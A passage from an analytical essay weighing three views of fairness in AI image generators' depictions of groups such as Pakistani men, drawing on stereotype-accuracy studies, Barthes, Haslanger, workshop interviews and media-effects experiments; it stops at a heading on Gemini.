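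Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that many stereotypes match the facts. In SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, he counts more than 50 studies of stereotype accuracy. A researcher might ask a class to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, then correlate the average answers with census data. Nearly all the correlations for averaged answers are above 0.50, as are about half of those for individuals' answers. According to a review he cites, fewer than 5 per cent of effects in social psychology are that large.

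If Jussim is right, fitting a stereotype doesn't prove that a set of pictures is inaccurate, because the stereotype may be roughly true. This supports the fact-matching view, since somebody has to check the pictures against the facts. Quillette's *Are Stereotypes Accurate* (2016) quotes a psychology textbook that asks whether a stereotype would be accurate if it described 30 per cent of a group, or 50, or 75. The fact-matching view can answer this old sceptical question for a set of pictures without choosing a threshold, because if 30 per cent of the men in a group have beards, 30 per cent of the men pictured should have them too.

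A high correlation, however, does not mean that the generated shares match the real ones. Suppose the real shares of bearded men in three countries are 30, 50 and 60 per cent, and a generator draws beards on 70, 90 and 100 per cent of the men. The correlation is perfect, but every generated share is 40 percentage points too high. Jussim and colleagues recognise the difference and note that researchers usually measure such discrepancies separately.

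The psychologists Bian and Cimpian raise the more basic objection that the studies test the wrong kind of belief. A statistical belief is about a proportion, such as that fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, while a generic belief is about the category as a whole. People agree that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although hardly any mosquitoes do, and disagree that "books are paperbacks", although most books are. Yet when people hear an unfamiliar generic statement, most assume that it holds for more than 90 per cent of the category. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, people could be good at estimating percentages and still hold inaccurate stereotypes.

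In the SPSP article, Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He would agree that Alaska is cold without thinking that it is cold everywhere every day. He also argues that if people had little idea of the real proportions, their estimates would hardly correlate with those proportions.

Bian and Cimpian accept that people's estimates of proportions may be largely accurate, but they doubt that people use them much. This is therefore a better reply to someone who thinks people are clueless about proportions. In one experiment they cite, generic beliefs predicted what participants expected of an unfamiliar individual better than the participants' own percentage estimates did. If that is typical, viewers could see an accurate set of pictures and still come away thinking simply that Pakistani men have beards. That possibility matters more for the second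 view of fairness.

The evidence is much less favourable to stereotypes about nations, as Jussim acknowledges. *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005) compared 3,989 people's beliefs about national character with measured personality and found that the two did not match. *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes* (McCrae, Chan and colleagues, 2013), which Jussim co-authored, reported a similar test in 26 countries, in which 3,323 people described the typical man or woman of a certain age in their own country. The correlation between stereotypes and measured personality was 0.12 for nationality, compared with 0.74 for age and 0.67 for gender. Canadians and Americans, for instance, have similar measured personalities but opposite ideas of what they are like.

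These participants were describing their own nations, so being insiders did not make them accurate. But McCrae and colleagues studied only personality and say their results do not extend to other national characteristics. People may well be better at judging how many of their compatriots have beards, because beards are visible.

Whether a stereotype is accurate may also depend on what it is compared with. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, links stereotypes of the two nations to how their people write. A stereotype could therefore be wrong about personality and still reflect something real about a nation.

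### Where the view succeeds and where it struggles

The view accounts very well for the complaint that everyone has a beard. On this view, the fault is that beards appear too often, and the remedy is to draw more men without them. It also explains why nobody can point to any one picture as wrong.

In another exchange about frequency in the Pakistan workshop, reported by Qadri and colleagues, a woman defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because a generator has to represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". PK-11 replied that one of the four pictures could show a woman "from a modern society". Neither gave a figure, and one picture in four could show such women too often. If only one woman in ten wore modern clothes (an invented figure), about two-thirds of the four-picture grids from an accurate generator would include no such woman. On this view, users who received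 those grids would have no grounds for complaint.

#### Missing figures

Where precise statistics were hard to get, Dehdashtian and colleagues treated the attribute as a matter of choice and assumed a 50 per cent chance that a person has it. Eight of the 15 real-world figures in their table appear to come from this rule, including the assumption that half of all Mexicans wear a sombrero. This casts doubt on their expectation that government and survey agencies can supply reliable data for most purposes.

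This can change the results substantially. Stable Diffusion 3 put sombreros on 17.6 per cent of the Mexicans it generated and scored zero. If the real figure were 1 per cent, its score would be 16.6, and FLUX.1's would rise from 8.6 to 57.6.

This gap is serious because clothing was one of the South Asian viewers' main complaints. Signs of poverty are harder still to check, because a census does not normally record how many of a city's streets look dusty. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the variety within a set of pictures, partly because large collections of real photographs from many countries are lacking.

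#### Choosing the reference group

Even with perfect data, somebody has to decide which population the images should match. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* uses the world population, while *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* uses US census figures. A generator whose faces were 11 per cent White would match the first but show far too few White people by the second. If the prompt is just "a person", neither population is obviously the right one.

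Naming a country narrows down which facts a picture should match but doesn't settle it. "A Pakistani woman" could mean any woman in Pakistan or the women one sees in a bazaar in Lahore, and the two groups dress differently. The same problem arises with events. An Indian participant told Qadri and colleagues that Mumbai celebrates the Hindu festival of Ganesh Chaturthi on a massive scale, that Bangalore probably does less, and that some families celebrate quietly. If the pictures had to match the number of households, many might show a family at home, whereas matching the number of people in the streets would make most of them show crowds in Mumbai.

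Whether a picture matches the facts also depends on the date. PK-11 said that one picture looked like Pakistan in the 1970s, so he may have accepted that it was once accurate. A set of pictures could match the figures for 1970 exactly and still be badly out of date. Most users presumably want pictures of the present, but prompts rarely include a year, and the latest survey may be several years old.

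A country's population may also be the wrong baseline. OASIS compares images generated from a request for a photo of an Iranian with the Iranian population. Photographers do not choose their subjects at random, so even a representative sample of photographs of Iranians would differ from a representative sample of Iranians.

More data would not resolve these choices, because they depend on what the user wants the pictures for. A developer can at least state which group the figures describe and check whether the result holds for others. Some results hold for nearly any group. Apart from clerics, it is hard to think of a group of Iranians in which 69 per cent wear turbans. The result for beards depends more on the group chosen, since the same share of bearded men could be about right for old men in villages and far too high for students in Tehran.

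#### Accurate sets that people still object to

Some sets of images match the statistics and are still open to objection. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found that the generators were relatively accurate for software developers, showing low shares of Black and Hispanic people that mirror the real workforce. A viewer might object that such pictures make the shortage look normal, and a defender of the fact-matching view can only answer that the shortage is real.

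Counting each detail separately also misses how the details go together. Suppose that half the men in a city have beards and half the streets are dusty. A generator could match both figures while putting every bearded man on a dusty street and every clean-shaven man in front of a bank. OASIS would give beards and dust a score of zero each. Counting combinations as well would solve this in principle, but ten yes-or-no details already make 1,024 combinations, and no ordinary survey covers them all.

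OASIS also does not detect attributes that are missing from pictures. Sri Lankan workshop participants noticed the lack of beaches and railway stations in the pictures of their country, but OASIS gives a score of zero to any attribute that appears too rarely. A researcher could get round this by counting pictures without beaches, but would first have to know that beaches matter to Sri Lankans. Someone has to decide which attributes matter before any counting starts, and in OASIS, ChatGPT proposed what to look for.

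Even a complete count could not settle some complaints. Jussim and colleagues point out that researchers can test the accuracy only of descriptive beliefs. They can check whether most Dutch people support legal marijuana, but not whether "girls should wear pink". A viewer who says that a picture makes Pakistanis look backward is partly making a value judgment. A survey of how many Pakistani men have beards cannot test whether having a beard is backward.

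## The view that accurate details can still express a stereotype

Counting beards leaves open what viewers take a beard to mean. On the second view of fairness this is a serious gap, because a picture can be accurate in every detail and still convey an unfair judgement about a group. The argument has five steps:

1. The prompt leaves a detail open. "A Pakistani man" does not mention a beard.
2. The picture fills the detail in, and the man has a beard.
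3. Viewers take the beard to be typical of Pakistani men, and not just a fact about this man.
4. Earlier pictures and news reports have tied such beards to a judgement, for example that the men who wear them are backward or dangerous.
5. The picture therefore conveys the judgement without showing anything false.

Few people would dispute that prompts leave details open, or that a portrait of a man has to show him with or without a beard. The argument depends mainly on whether viewers generalise from the man in the picture and whether they already associate his beard with something else. For a viewer who does neither, the picture conveys only what it shows.

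### The soldier on the magazine cover

The classic example of an accurate picture with a questionable message comes from Barthes's *Mythologies* (1957). Barthes describes a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* on which a young black soldier in French uniform salutes with his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. That is what the picture denotes. But Barthes also sees that he is supposed to conclude that France is a great empire, that its subjects serve it faithfully whatever their colour, and that this soldier's zeal is the best answer to critics of colonialism.

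Barthes explains the effect as one sign on top of another. The coloured shapes on the cover stand for a soldier saluting, and the saluting soldier then stands for the French empire. Barthes calls the second sign a myth, meaning that it makes something with a history, such as an empire, look natural and beyond argument, not that it tells a false story. The soldier's own history has to recede, because a reader who asked where he came from, or how freely he had enlisted, would be less inclined to draw a conclusion about France.

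A real photograph can do all of this. Barthes holds that myth hides nothing but distorts what it shows. If a critic accused the magazine of propaganda, its editors could reply that a soldier really did salute. Barthes calls this kind of defence an alibi. But one salute is very weak evidence of what millions of colonised people thought of France, and no evidence that France was right to rule them.

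A defender of generated pictures has a similar alibi, because many men in Pakistan do have beards. The cover also shows that a connotation can be objectionable without insulting the person in the picture, since the soldier looks dignified. But Barthes gives only his own reading of the cover. He did not ask the other customers for theirs, and some of them may have seen only a soldier saluting.

### From one man to Pakistani men in general

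A portrait by itself is more like the sentence "this man has a beard" than "Pakistani men have beards". The first sentence is about one man, while the second is a generic, which expresses the kind of belief that Bian and Cimpian contrast with beliefs about proportions. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2026), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, propose that this difference affects how children learn about social groups. On their account, children who hear "Girls like pink" infer that girls are a natural, objective category with distinctive features, and even an uncontroversial generic such as "Girls are great at math" can have this effect.

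For viewers to take the man in the picture as an example of Pakistani men, they therefore need something more, such as a label, which works through what Barthes calls anchorage, or repetition. A viewer who has seen four pictures of Pakistani men, all bearded, has some reason to generalise, at least about what the generator tends to draw. Rhodes and colleagues write about children and language, so their work makes it plausible that adults generalise from labelled pictures but does not show that they do.

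Even a true generalisation can mislead. In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, the philosopher Haslanger (2010) considers the claim that women are more submissive than men. She accepts that this is true under male dominance. But a person who makes the claim normally implies that women are submissive because of something about women, when the explanation is the social relations in which they live. Haslanger therefore calls such claims "systematically misleading", and thinks that people can be right to deny them, even though the facts seem to support them, because the denial blocks the false implication.

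She draws on a distinction by the psychologists Prasada and Dillingham between two ways of connecting a feature with a category. People think that Fido has four legs because he is a dog, and that something is wrong with him if he has three. They know that many barns are red, but they do not think that a barn is red because it is a barn. A viewer who connects beards with Pakistani men in the first way will find a clean-shaven man somehow less Pakistani, while a viewer who connects them in the second way has learned only that beards are common.

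Haslanger does not discuss pictures, and her argument fits signs of poverty better than it fits beards. Suppose a generator showed Dalits cleaning streets and sewers as often as they do in life. The set would be accurate, but it could suggest that such work suits Dalits and would leave out how the caste system pushes them into it. Most beards have no comparable injustice behind them, since a man may wear one because of his faith, his age or fashion. For beards, the argument has to rely on what viewers associate with them.

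### Where the judgement comes from

Stuart Hall argues in *The Spectacle of the "Other"* (1997) that pictures gain meaning from one another. He calls all the images through which a society represents difference at a given time a "regime of representation". One of his examples is a British magazine cover showing black sprinters in the 1988 Olympic 100 metres final, which Ben Johnson won before testing positive for steroids. The photograph shows the race accurately, but Hall thinks it can suggest both a triumph and the idea that black people fail even at the height of their achievement. He thinks viewers find the second meaning partly because they have seen it in other pictures.

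Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) makes a similar argument about European writing on the Middle East. One of his main examples is Edward Lane's *Manners and Customs of the Modern Egyptians* (1836), which is full of patient, first-hand description. It became such an authority on the whole region that the French writer Gérard de Nerval copied passages from it to describe villages in Syria. Lane's descriptions may well have been true of Egypt, but Nerval's use of them helped to create a single "Orient" in which one village could stand in for another. Said also criticizes the newsreels and press photographs of his own time, which showed Arabs in angry or miserable crowds and seldom as individuals.

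Accurate reports can add up to a false impression if editors choose them unevenly. The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), a US research organisation that studies American Muslims, cites a finding that terror attacks by Muslim extremists received over 350 per cent more coverage than attacks by others between 2008 and 2015, although non-Muslims carried out most of the attacks. Somebody who watched only truthful reports could still be badly wrong about who commits terrorism. The second view is therefore closer to the first than it looks, because the judgement comes partly from a set with the wrong proportions. But that set is everything the viewer has seen, and a developer who corrects a generator's output changes only a small part of it.

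A cue can also be evidence. In an invented example, a quarter of the men in a country are very devout, and 90 per cent of them have beards, compared with 50 per cent of the other men. Then 60 per cent of all men have beards, and 37.5 per cent of the bearded men are very devout. A viewer who sees a beard can reasonably think the man somewhat more likely to be very devout, but would be wrong more often than right to assume that he is. Going from "devout" to "backward" is a value judgement that figures of this kind don't support.

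Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that a stereotype has statistical support. Arena, in *On the Discomfort with the Accuracy Criterion*, describes scholars who want to separate stereotypes with such support from those without it. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping*, argues that applying a stereotype does not improve the accuracy of a judgement about an individual as easily as others have claimed, and that many factors determine whether it does. In the simple case of the bearded men, the link between beards and devoutness is real, but whether it helps a viewer depends on how much he changes his judgement because of it.

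### Stereotyping as an act

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to describe what the output itself does, rather than what viewers infer from it. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin founded, separates three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order, and the illocution is the request that a speaker makes by using them. The perlocution is what happens as a result, which might be that somebody passes the salt or passes the pepper instead.

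Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping as an act of the second kind, like requesting. An output stereotypes a group if it presents the members as similar to one another and different from other groups, and treats the characteristic they share as a mark of being a real member. The content can be negative, neutral or flattering. The harm belongs to the third kind and is the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy, which means fixing it more firmly in place.

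Their definition does not refer to whether the output is true. "Most Pakistani men have beards" and "a real Pakistani man has a beard" imply different things about clean-shaven Pakistanis, and that difference would remain even if every man in the country had a beard. This distinction probably shows most clearly how an accurate detail can belong to a stereotype.

Under the same framework, a detail can appear without expressing a stereotype. Corvi and colleagues hold that merely bringing a hierarchy to mind does not entrench it. Their example is a question about popular hangouts for the local gay community, which mentions a social group without ranking it. By this standard, a single picture of a bearded man with the caption "Pakistani man" might only bring a group to mind. A page of twenty such men comes closer to stereotyping, because it presents them as alike.

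Corvi and colleagues also distinguish stereotyping a group from demeaning it, for instance by associating it with dirt. Ugandan viewers' complaints in *Back to the Communities* seem to involve both. The researchers suggest that viewers found so many pictures demeaning partly because they showed only the countryside and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Showing all Ugandans as villagers treats them as alike, but whether it also demeans them depends on what viewers think of villagers.

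However, the framework covers only text. Corvi and colleagues think others could adapt it to images, but they don't do so themselves. They also consider whether a type of output occurs rather than how often, which makes the framework harder to apply to generated pictures, where the judgement depends heavily on how many of the men shown have beards.

### A set with the right number of beards

Suppose exactly 60 per cent of Pakistani men have beards, and a generator puts beards on exactly 60 of every 100 Pakistani men it draws. Suppose also that the beards are the right length and appear on men of the right ages in the right surroundings. On the fact-matching view, there is nothing to object to. Someone who thinks accurate details can still express a stereotype can still raise several objections, some better than others.

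*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) separates the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, meaning whether a person can safely extend it to new cases. Munton argues that people who believe a statistic also assume something, usually without noticing, about the circumstances in which it holds, and that this assumption can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* illustrates the mistake with Dalmatians. A friend asks whether to have her Dalmatian spayed, and you tell her not to bother because you have found that almost all Dalmatians in Britain are infertile. But they are infertile because their owners have had them spayed.

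Viewers could make the same mistake about beards. Suppose 80 per cent of men over 35 have beards and 40 per cent of younger men do, and the two groups are the same size, so the overall figure is 60 per cent. Somebody who expects six in ten Pakistani students to have beards will be 20 percentage points too high, and the figure could be further off for men whose parents moved to Manchester. This is a real error, but the pictures are no more to blame for it than a survey report giving the same figure. They may even be less to blame, since an attentive viewer could see that beards are more common among the older men.

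Another objection is that hardly anybody sees the whole set. An editor who needs one picture for an article about Pakistan may choose a bearded man because readers will more readily recognise him as Pakistani. If many editors did this, most of the published pictures would show beards even though the generator had the proportions right. That would be a reason to look at how people use generated pictures, but a weak criticism of the set, since the editor had 40 other men to choose from.

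Each of the 60 bearded men can still remind a viewer of news footage, whatever the other 40 look like. The 40 should help show that a man does not need a beard to be Pakistani, but they may not be enough. Haslanger cites the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's explanation of why people accept the generic claim that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus: when a property is dangerous, people generalise from a few cases because a warning is useful. If a viewer already sees a long beard as a sign of danger, a few long beards may be enough to make them associate the whole set with danger.

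This last objection is only partly convincing. It explains why correct proportions don't remove a bad association. But people can make the same association when they see a photograph of a real bearded man, or the man himself walking through Lahore, and nobody would accuse him of misrepresenting Pakistanis. Once beards are as common in the pictures as in life, most of the fault lies with the association and the people who keep spreading it. A developer may still have reasons to be careful, for example about which picture comes first, but they are reasons of tact or prudence.

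The second view is much stronger for the set of Dalit street cleaners, because those pictures could be accurate in every proportion and still encourage a false explanation of what they show.

### The objection that a machine has no point of view

The editors of *Paris-Match* chose the saluting soldier and may have wanted to defend the empire, but an image generator has no opinion of Pakistan. One could argue that its pictures therefore can't express one, and that a viewer who sees contempt in them is imagining it.

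Corvi and colleagues agree that generative systems have no intentions, so they reject theories that define an utterance's meaning as what the speaker intended. They instead base meaning on "uptake", the hearer's interpretation of an output according to shared conventions. People can understand a generated sentence without assuming that anybody meant it, because they know how people use such sentences. They could understand a generated picture in the same way.

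The reply works, but it separates the meaning of the picture from the attitude of anyone behind it. When the young man in the Pakistan workshop said "I don't know what they think of us", he was inferring somebody's opinion from the pictures. If nobody chose the details, that inference may be mistaken, even if he is right about what the pictures suggest.

The lack of a point of view can also make an output more persuasive. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, then showed them another answer and let them change their own. When participants believed that a differing answer came from an AI, they changed theirs about a third of the time, whatever its true source. When they believed that it came from a person, they changed theirs 17 per cent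 of the time if it actually came from an AI and 11 per cent if it came from a person. The task did not involve stereotypes, but the results suggest that viewers may discount a machine's output less than a magazine's.

### The objection that the meaning is only in the beholder

People differ in whether they see a stereotype in the same kind of picture. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), a study with 17 interviews, people with personal connections to the group or profession in a picture were often more sensitive to stereotypical cues. In *Back to the Communities*, Ugandan participants thought that stereotypes of their country could harm its tourism, while Swiss participants thought the opposite about stereotypes of Switzerland. A sceptic could conclude that the stereotype comes from the viewer and not from the picture.

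A picture's connotations depend on its viewers, just as a word's meaning depends on the people who use it. An association matters when enough people share it to make it predictable. Developers can ignore one person's dislike of beards that comes from having had a cruel uncle. But an association that millions of people have picked up from the same news coverage is a fact about the audience, and anyone who publishes for that audience can take it into account.

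The sceptic is also right that the people who object to these pictures mostly do not accept the judgement themselves. A Pakistani viewer who dislikes the beards, for example, expects foreigners to conclude that Pakistanis are backward. His discomfort is good evidence that he knows of the association, but weak evidence that foreigners hold it, and weaker still that the picture will strengthen it. Only foreigners' own responses can settle those last two claims.

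### The objection that nothing could refute the claim

If accuracy is no defence, a critic can object to any picture, saying that a bearded man repeats a stereotype or that a clean-shaven one erases the bearded majority. Said's approach especially invites this worry, because he advises readers to examine a text's style, setting and figures of speech rather than whether it is correct. Lee Jussim makes a related complaint in his SPSP reply to Bian and Cimpian, accusing them of trying to settle an empirical question "by declaration".

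Parts of the view that accurate details can still express a stereotype can't be tested by studying viewers. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output that reproduces a harmful hierarchy entrenches it at the moment of generation, before it has changed anyone's beliefs. By that definition, a stereotyping picture does harm even if nobody ever looks at it. Their framework also covers effects on beliefs and feelings, which researchers can test.

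The five-step argument could be tested with two versions of one portrait, identical except that the man has a beard in one. Half the viewers would see the caption "a Pakistani man" and half would see no caption, and all would rate how devout, modern or threatening they think Pakistani men are in general. If the beard made no difference to these ratings, the argument would be wrong about this cue. If it made the same difference with and without the caption, the label would not be what leads viewers to treat the man as an example of Pakistani men.

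The design of *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) comes fairly close to this in one respect. Its researchers generated images from prompts in sets of three, one asking for a stereotype, one for its opposite and one for neither. Twelve raters scored 100 such cases from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical), in random order and without knowing which image came from which prompt. The scores could therefore have shown that neutral prompts produce images no more stereotypical than prompts for the opposite. But the raters were student volunteers from the researchers' own group who knew they were looking for stereotypes, so their scores show what people can find in a picture when they look for it, but not what an ordinary viewer would believe after seeing it.

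### The objection that no harm has been shown

A critic can accept that pictures have connotations and still question whether those pictures change anyone's mind. Several experiments are relevant, but none of those described below showed participants AI-generated pictures of a nation or a religion.

The study closest in method is another by Glickman and Sharot. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men, although men of all races hold only 44.3 per cent of these jobs in the United States. In each of 100 trials, participants first looked at six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for a second and a half, before repeating the original task.

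Among participants who saw the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The experiment had 100 participants, and Glickman and Sharot replicated the result with a slightly different task. This is good evidence that viewers treat generated pictures as information about what is typical, even when they know that an AI made them. It doesn't show that viewers adopt a value judgement, since the researchers didn't ask whether participants now thought better or worse of anyone. The researchers also leave open how long the effect lasts.

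Another result from the same research favours the fact-matching view. In one experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Feedback from a biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, while feedback from an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. If people learn from pictures in the same way, a set with the right share of bearded men should give viewers a better idea of how many Pakistani men have beards. But moving dots have no connotations, so the experiment can't show what else viewers would learn from the pictures.

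Other studies using depictions of people have broadly similar findings. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), whose title states its main result, compared stereotypical with counter-stereotypical media depictions in three experiments with 1,800 participants. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues studied gender bias by having 1,881 people use a simulated image generator whose output the researchers controlled.

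The direction of the effect is not always predictable. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters gave generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and real faces 2.99. People who had seen generated faces then rated the same real candidates lower. This looks like a contrast effect, in which real people look worse by comparison. If pictures of stern men with long beards had a similar effect, a real Pakistani with a short beard might seem unusually modern to viewers.

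The best evidence on judgements about a religion comes from television news. Saleem, Prot, Anderson and Lemieux (2017) randomly assigned 400 non-Muslim Americans to watch one of three news clips about Muslims or no clip. The first clip was about six Muslim men who had planned to attack Fort Dix, a US army base, in 2007. The second was about a high school that moved football practice so that Muslim students could fast during Ramadan, and the third was about Muslims who volunteered at Christmas. Participants then rated how aggressive Muslims are and how far they supported policies such as denying Muslim Americans the vote or using military force in Muslim countries. The table shows the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more hostility.

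| Clip | Muslims are aggressive (1–5) | Restrict Muslim Americans' rights (1–6) | Military action in Muslim countries (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Dix plot | 2.70 | 2.40 | 3.07 |
| No clip | 2.29 | 2.13 | 2.85 |
| Ramadan football practice | 2.13 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| Christmas volunteers | 1.97 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

All three clips were real news items, and the first reported a real plot. Two or three minutes of accurate reporting about six men raised people's estimate of how aggressive Muslims are in general by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This result is very close to what the second view claims, except that the clip stated alarming facts outright, which a portrait of a bearded man does not do.

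The Ramadan clip is in some ways a better comparison because it showed religious observance without violence. Its viewers were less willing to restrict Muslim Americans' rights than people who had seen no clip, a statistically significant difference. Being visibly devout evidently did not make these Muslims look threatening, at least in a friendly story that included an interview. A caption or setting might provide similar context for a generated picture. The result is also evidence against simply assuming that religious cues lead American viewers to hostile conclusions.

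Saleem and colleagues also surveyed 719 students and found that those who reported seeing more news about Muslim terrorists were more supportive of military action in Muslim countries, after allowing for politics, age and several other factors. This fits the idea that the effect builds up over time, but people who already favour military action may watch or remember more of this news.

The differences are smaller for entertainment. For ISPU's *Stereotypes on Screen*, researchers recruited participants between November 2024 and January 2025 and randomly assigned them to watch depictions of Muslims. Those who saw negative depictions supported anti-Muslim policies at an average of 2.32 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.10 for those who saw positive ones. For anti-democratic policies, the gap was 0.37 points. Because these figures compare the two groups only with each other, they can't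 show whether negative depictions increased hostility or positive ones reduced it.

How far such results carry over depends on the step of the argument. People seem to learn what is typical in many domains, since they did so with financial managers and moving dots, and there is little reason to think that beards would be an exception. Judgements may carry over between religions to some extent. Bleich, Carpenter and van der Veen (2021), in *Assessing the Effect of Media Tone on Attitudes toward Muslims*, found that positive and negative articles shifted attitudes towards Catholics as well as Muslims, with anxiety accounting for much of the effect. However, those articles were openly positive or negative, whereas any tone in a picture of a dusty street or a long tunic comes from the viewer.

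Generated pictures of a nation probably affect viewers' beliefs more when the viewers know little else about it. Saleem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that media stereotypes do the most damage to groups that people rarely meet. Most adults in Britain or the United States have some idea of who works in finance, but many have never been to Pakistan or talked at length with anyone who has. A few generated pictures could therefore shift their beliefs about Pakistani men by more than the six percentage points in the experiment on financial managers. A viewer in Lahore sees hundreds of men every week, so the same pictures should hardly change his idea of how many have beards.

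## The view that removing the cues misrepresents the group too

If beards have bad associations, a developer can avoid complaints by stopping the generator from drawing them. People who hold the third view of fairness think this would instead wrong the people left out of the pictures. Many Pakistani men have beards, many Pakistani women cover their heads, and many families live on dusty streets. A company that removes these people because they look bad has accepted that judgement of them.

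One argument against removing the cues is that it can make the images less accurate. If six in ten men have beards, a set of images in which nobody has one is off by 60 percentage points, while a set in which everybody has one is off by 40. An audit could easily miss this, since OASIS counts only overrepresentation and would give a perfect score to a generator that drew no beards.

The rest of the case is about respect. A man with a long beard has reason to feel insulted if he learns that engineers removed men like him to improve Pakistan's image. This argument borrows from the second view, because it treats an absence as having a connotation. But someone who receives four pictures of clean-shaven men can't tell that anybody removed the beards, so the correction mainly insults people who know about it or who keep looking for themselves in the pictures.

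Removing beards from pictures of ordinary men can also strengthen the association between beards and militancy that it was meant to weaken. Suppose users request 100 pictures of ordinary Pakistani men and 10 of militants, and the generator draws beards on 60 of the ordinary men and 9 of the militants. About 13 per cent of the bearded men are militants. If the developer cuts the number of bearded ordinary men to 6 and doesn't change the pictures of militants, that share rises to 60 per cent.

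### The argument over "clean" pictures

Participants in the Pakistan workshop argued about this directly. Qadri and colleagues report that one of them, PK-4, asked the others what they expected of AI: "Do we want [the images] to wash away our sins?" He asked whether the pictures should leave out electricity poles and be "very clean", and said he would not always want a positive picture because it would not be accurate.

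The researchers present another man, PK-2, as agreeing with PK-4, but his quoted words are closer to a defence of letting the generator idealise. He saw a tension between artistic expression and realism, and thought that asking for pictures that are "too real" restricts what AI can do as an artist. He may still have agreed with PK-4 during the discussion.

"Country officials or ambassadors" want the best images of Pakistan and will want them "whitewashed", said PK-1, a woman from Punjab, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles". Her examples are fairly mild, since people can be fond of the stray cats on their street but are less likely to be fond of an open sewer. Everyone in the Pakistani group had at least a secondary education, so the poorest residents of such streets may not have been represented.

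Participants disagreed more sharply about women's clothes. Some thought that pictures showing only traditional clothes would suggest Pakistan was not modern. Others replied that the pictures still reflected some women, and that the generator should keep them. PK-7, a young woman who defended the traditional clothes, had called a crop top "very me", so pictures that met her standard would seldom show women dressed like her.

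PK-11 asked for a change to only one picture in four. But his phrase "from a modern society" implies that a woman in traditional clothes does not come from one, although she might be a software engineer. People who hold the third view object to this inference. PK-7's contrast between "the culture" and "a small minority of women" has the opposite fault, because it puts women in Western clothes outside the culture.

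### More hijabs and less diversity

The Kashmiri participant who thought more hijabs meant less diversity connected them with attempts in the "First World" to include Muslims. She did not ask for them to be removed.

Qadri and colleagues go further and describe the model as attempting a Western kind of diversity. Their study does not show this. The generator may have drawn hijabs simply because they are common in captioned photographs of Kashmiri women, but her point about diversity holds either way.

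One way to measure variety is the chance that two pictures picked at random differ, here in whether the woman wears a hijab. If a developer raises the share of hijabs in pictures of London women from 5 to 20 per cent, that chance rises from 9.5 to 32 per cent. If the developer makes the same 15-point change in pictures of Kashmiri women, from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance falls from 32 to 9.5 per cent. A single worldwide instruction to include more hijabs would therefore increase variety in the London pictures and reduce it in the Kashmiri ones.

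### Positive for whom?

Film critics had this argument long before image generators existed. In *Unthinking Eurocentrism* (1994), Ella Shohat and Robert Stam criticise the habit of judging films by whether they contain "positive images" of a group, though they understand why people do it. Marginalised groups have little control over how the media portray them, so audiences see each character as representing the whole group, whereas nobody sees one white villain as representing all white people.

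Shohat and Stam nevertheless think that positive images are a poor remedy. A film in which every member of a group is admirable suggests a lack of confidence in the group, whose members usually know that they are not perfect. It is also unclear who decides what counts as positive. In a western, a Native American who spies for the settlers may be a good character to a white audience and a traitor to his own people. A film can also be full of dignified characters and still tell the story from the settlers' point of view.

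The question of who decides what counts as a positive image also applies to generated pictures. A clean-shaven man in a suit in front of a glass tower is a positive image by the standards of a business magazine, but a devout shopkeeper might see nothing wrong with the original picture of a man like himself. The criticism of perfect characters applies less well, because a film has two hours to make someone complicated and a portrait does not. With portraits, most of the room for complexity is in the variety across a set of pictures.

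Polished pictures suit officials, but tourism is a more complicated case. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) points out that the tourist industry in Africa sells wildlife, savannah and "unspoiled communities" to wealthy outsiders. It recalls that Delta Air Lines once represented Ghana with a giraffe, although the country has none. Some communities perform the stereotype themselves because visitors pay to see it, which scholars call autoexoticism. A tourist board might therefore want to remove the electricity poles from a picture and keep the thatched huts, making it both cleaner and more stereotyped.

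Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) predicts that African digital nomads, the affluent middle class and the diaspora will build custom image tools that avoid or at least reduce biased pictures of the continent. These groups are well placed to correct what offends them, but they may be slower to notice if farm labourers disappear from the results. Poorer people can also have practical reasons for wanting hardship shown. A picture of a street without its flooding, for instance, does little for residents who want the city to build drains.

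### What happened with Gemini

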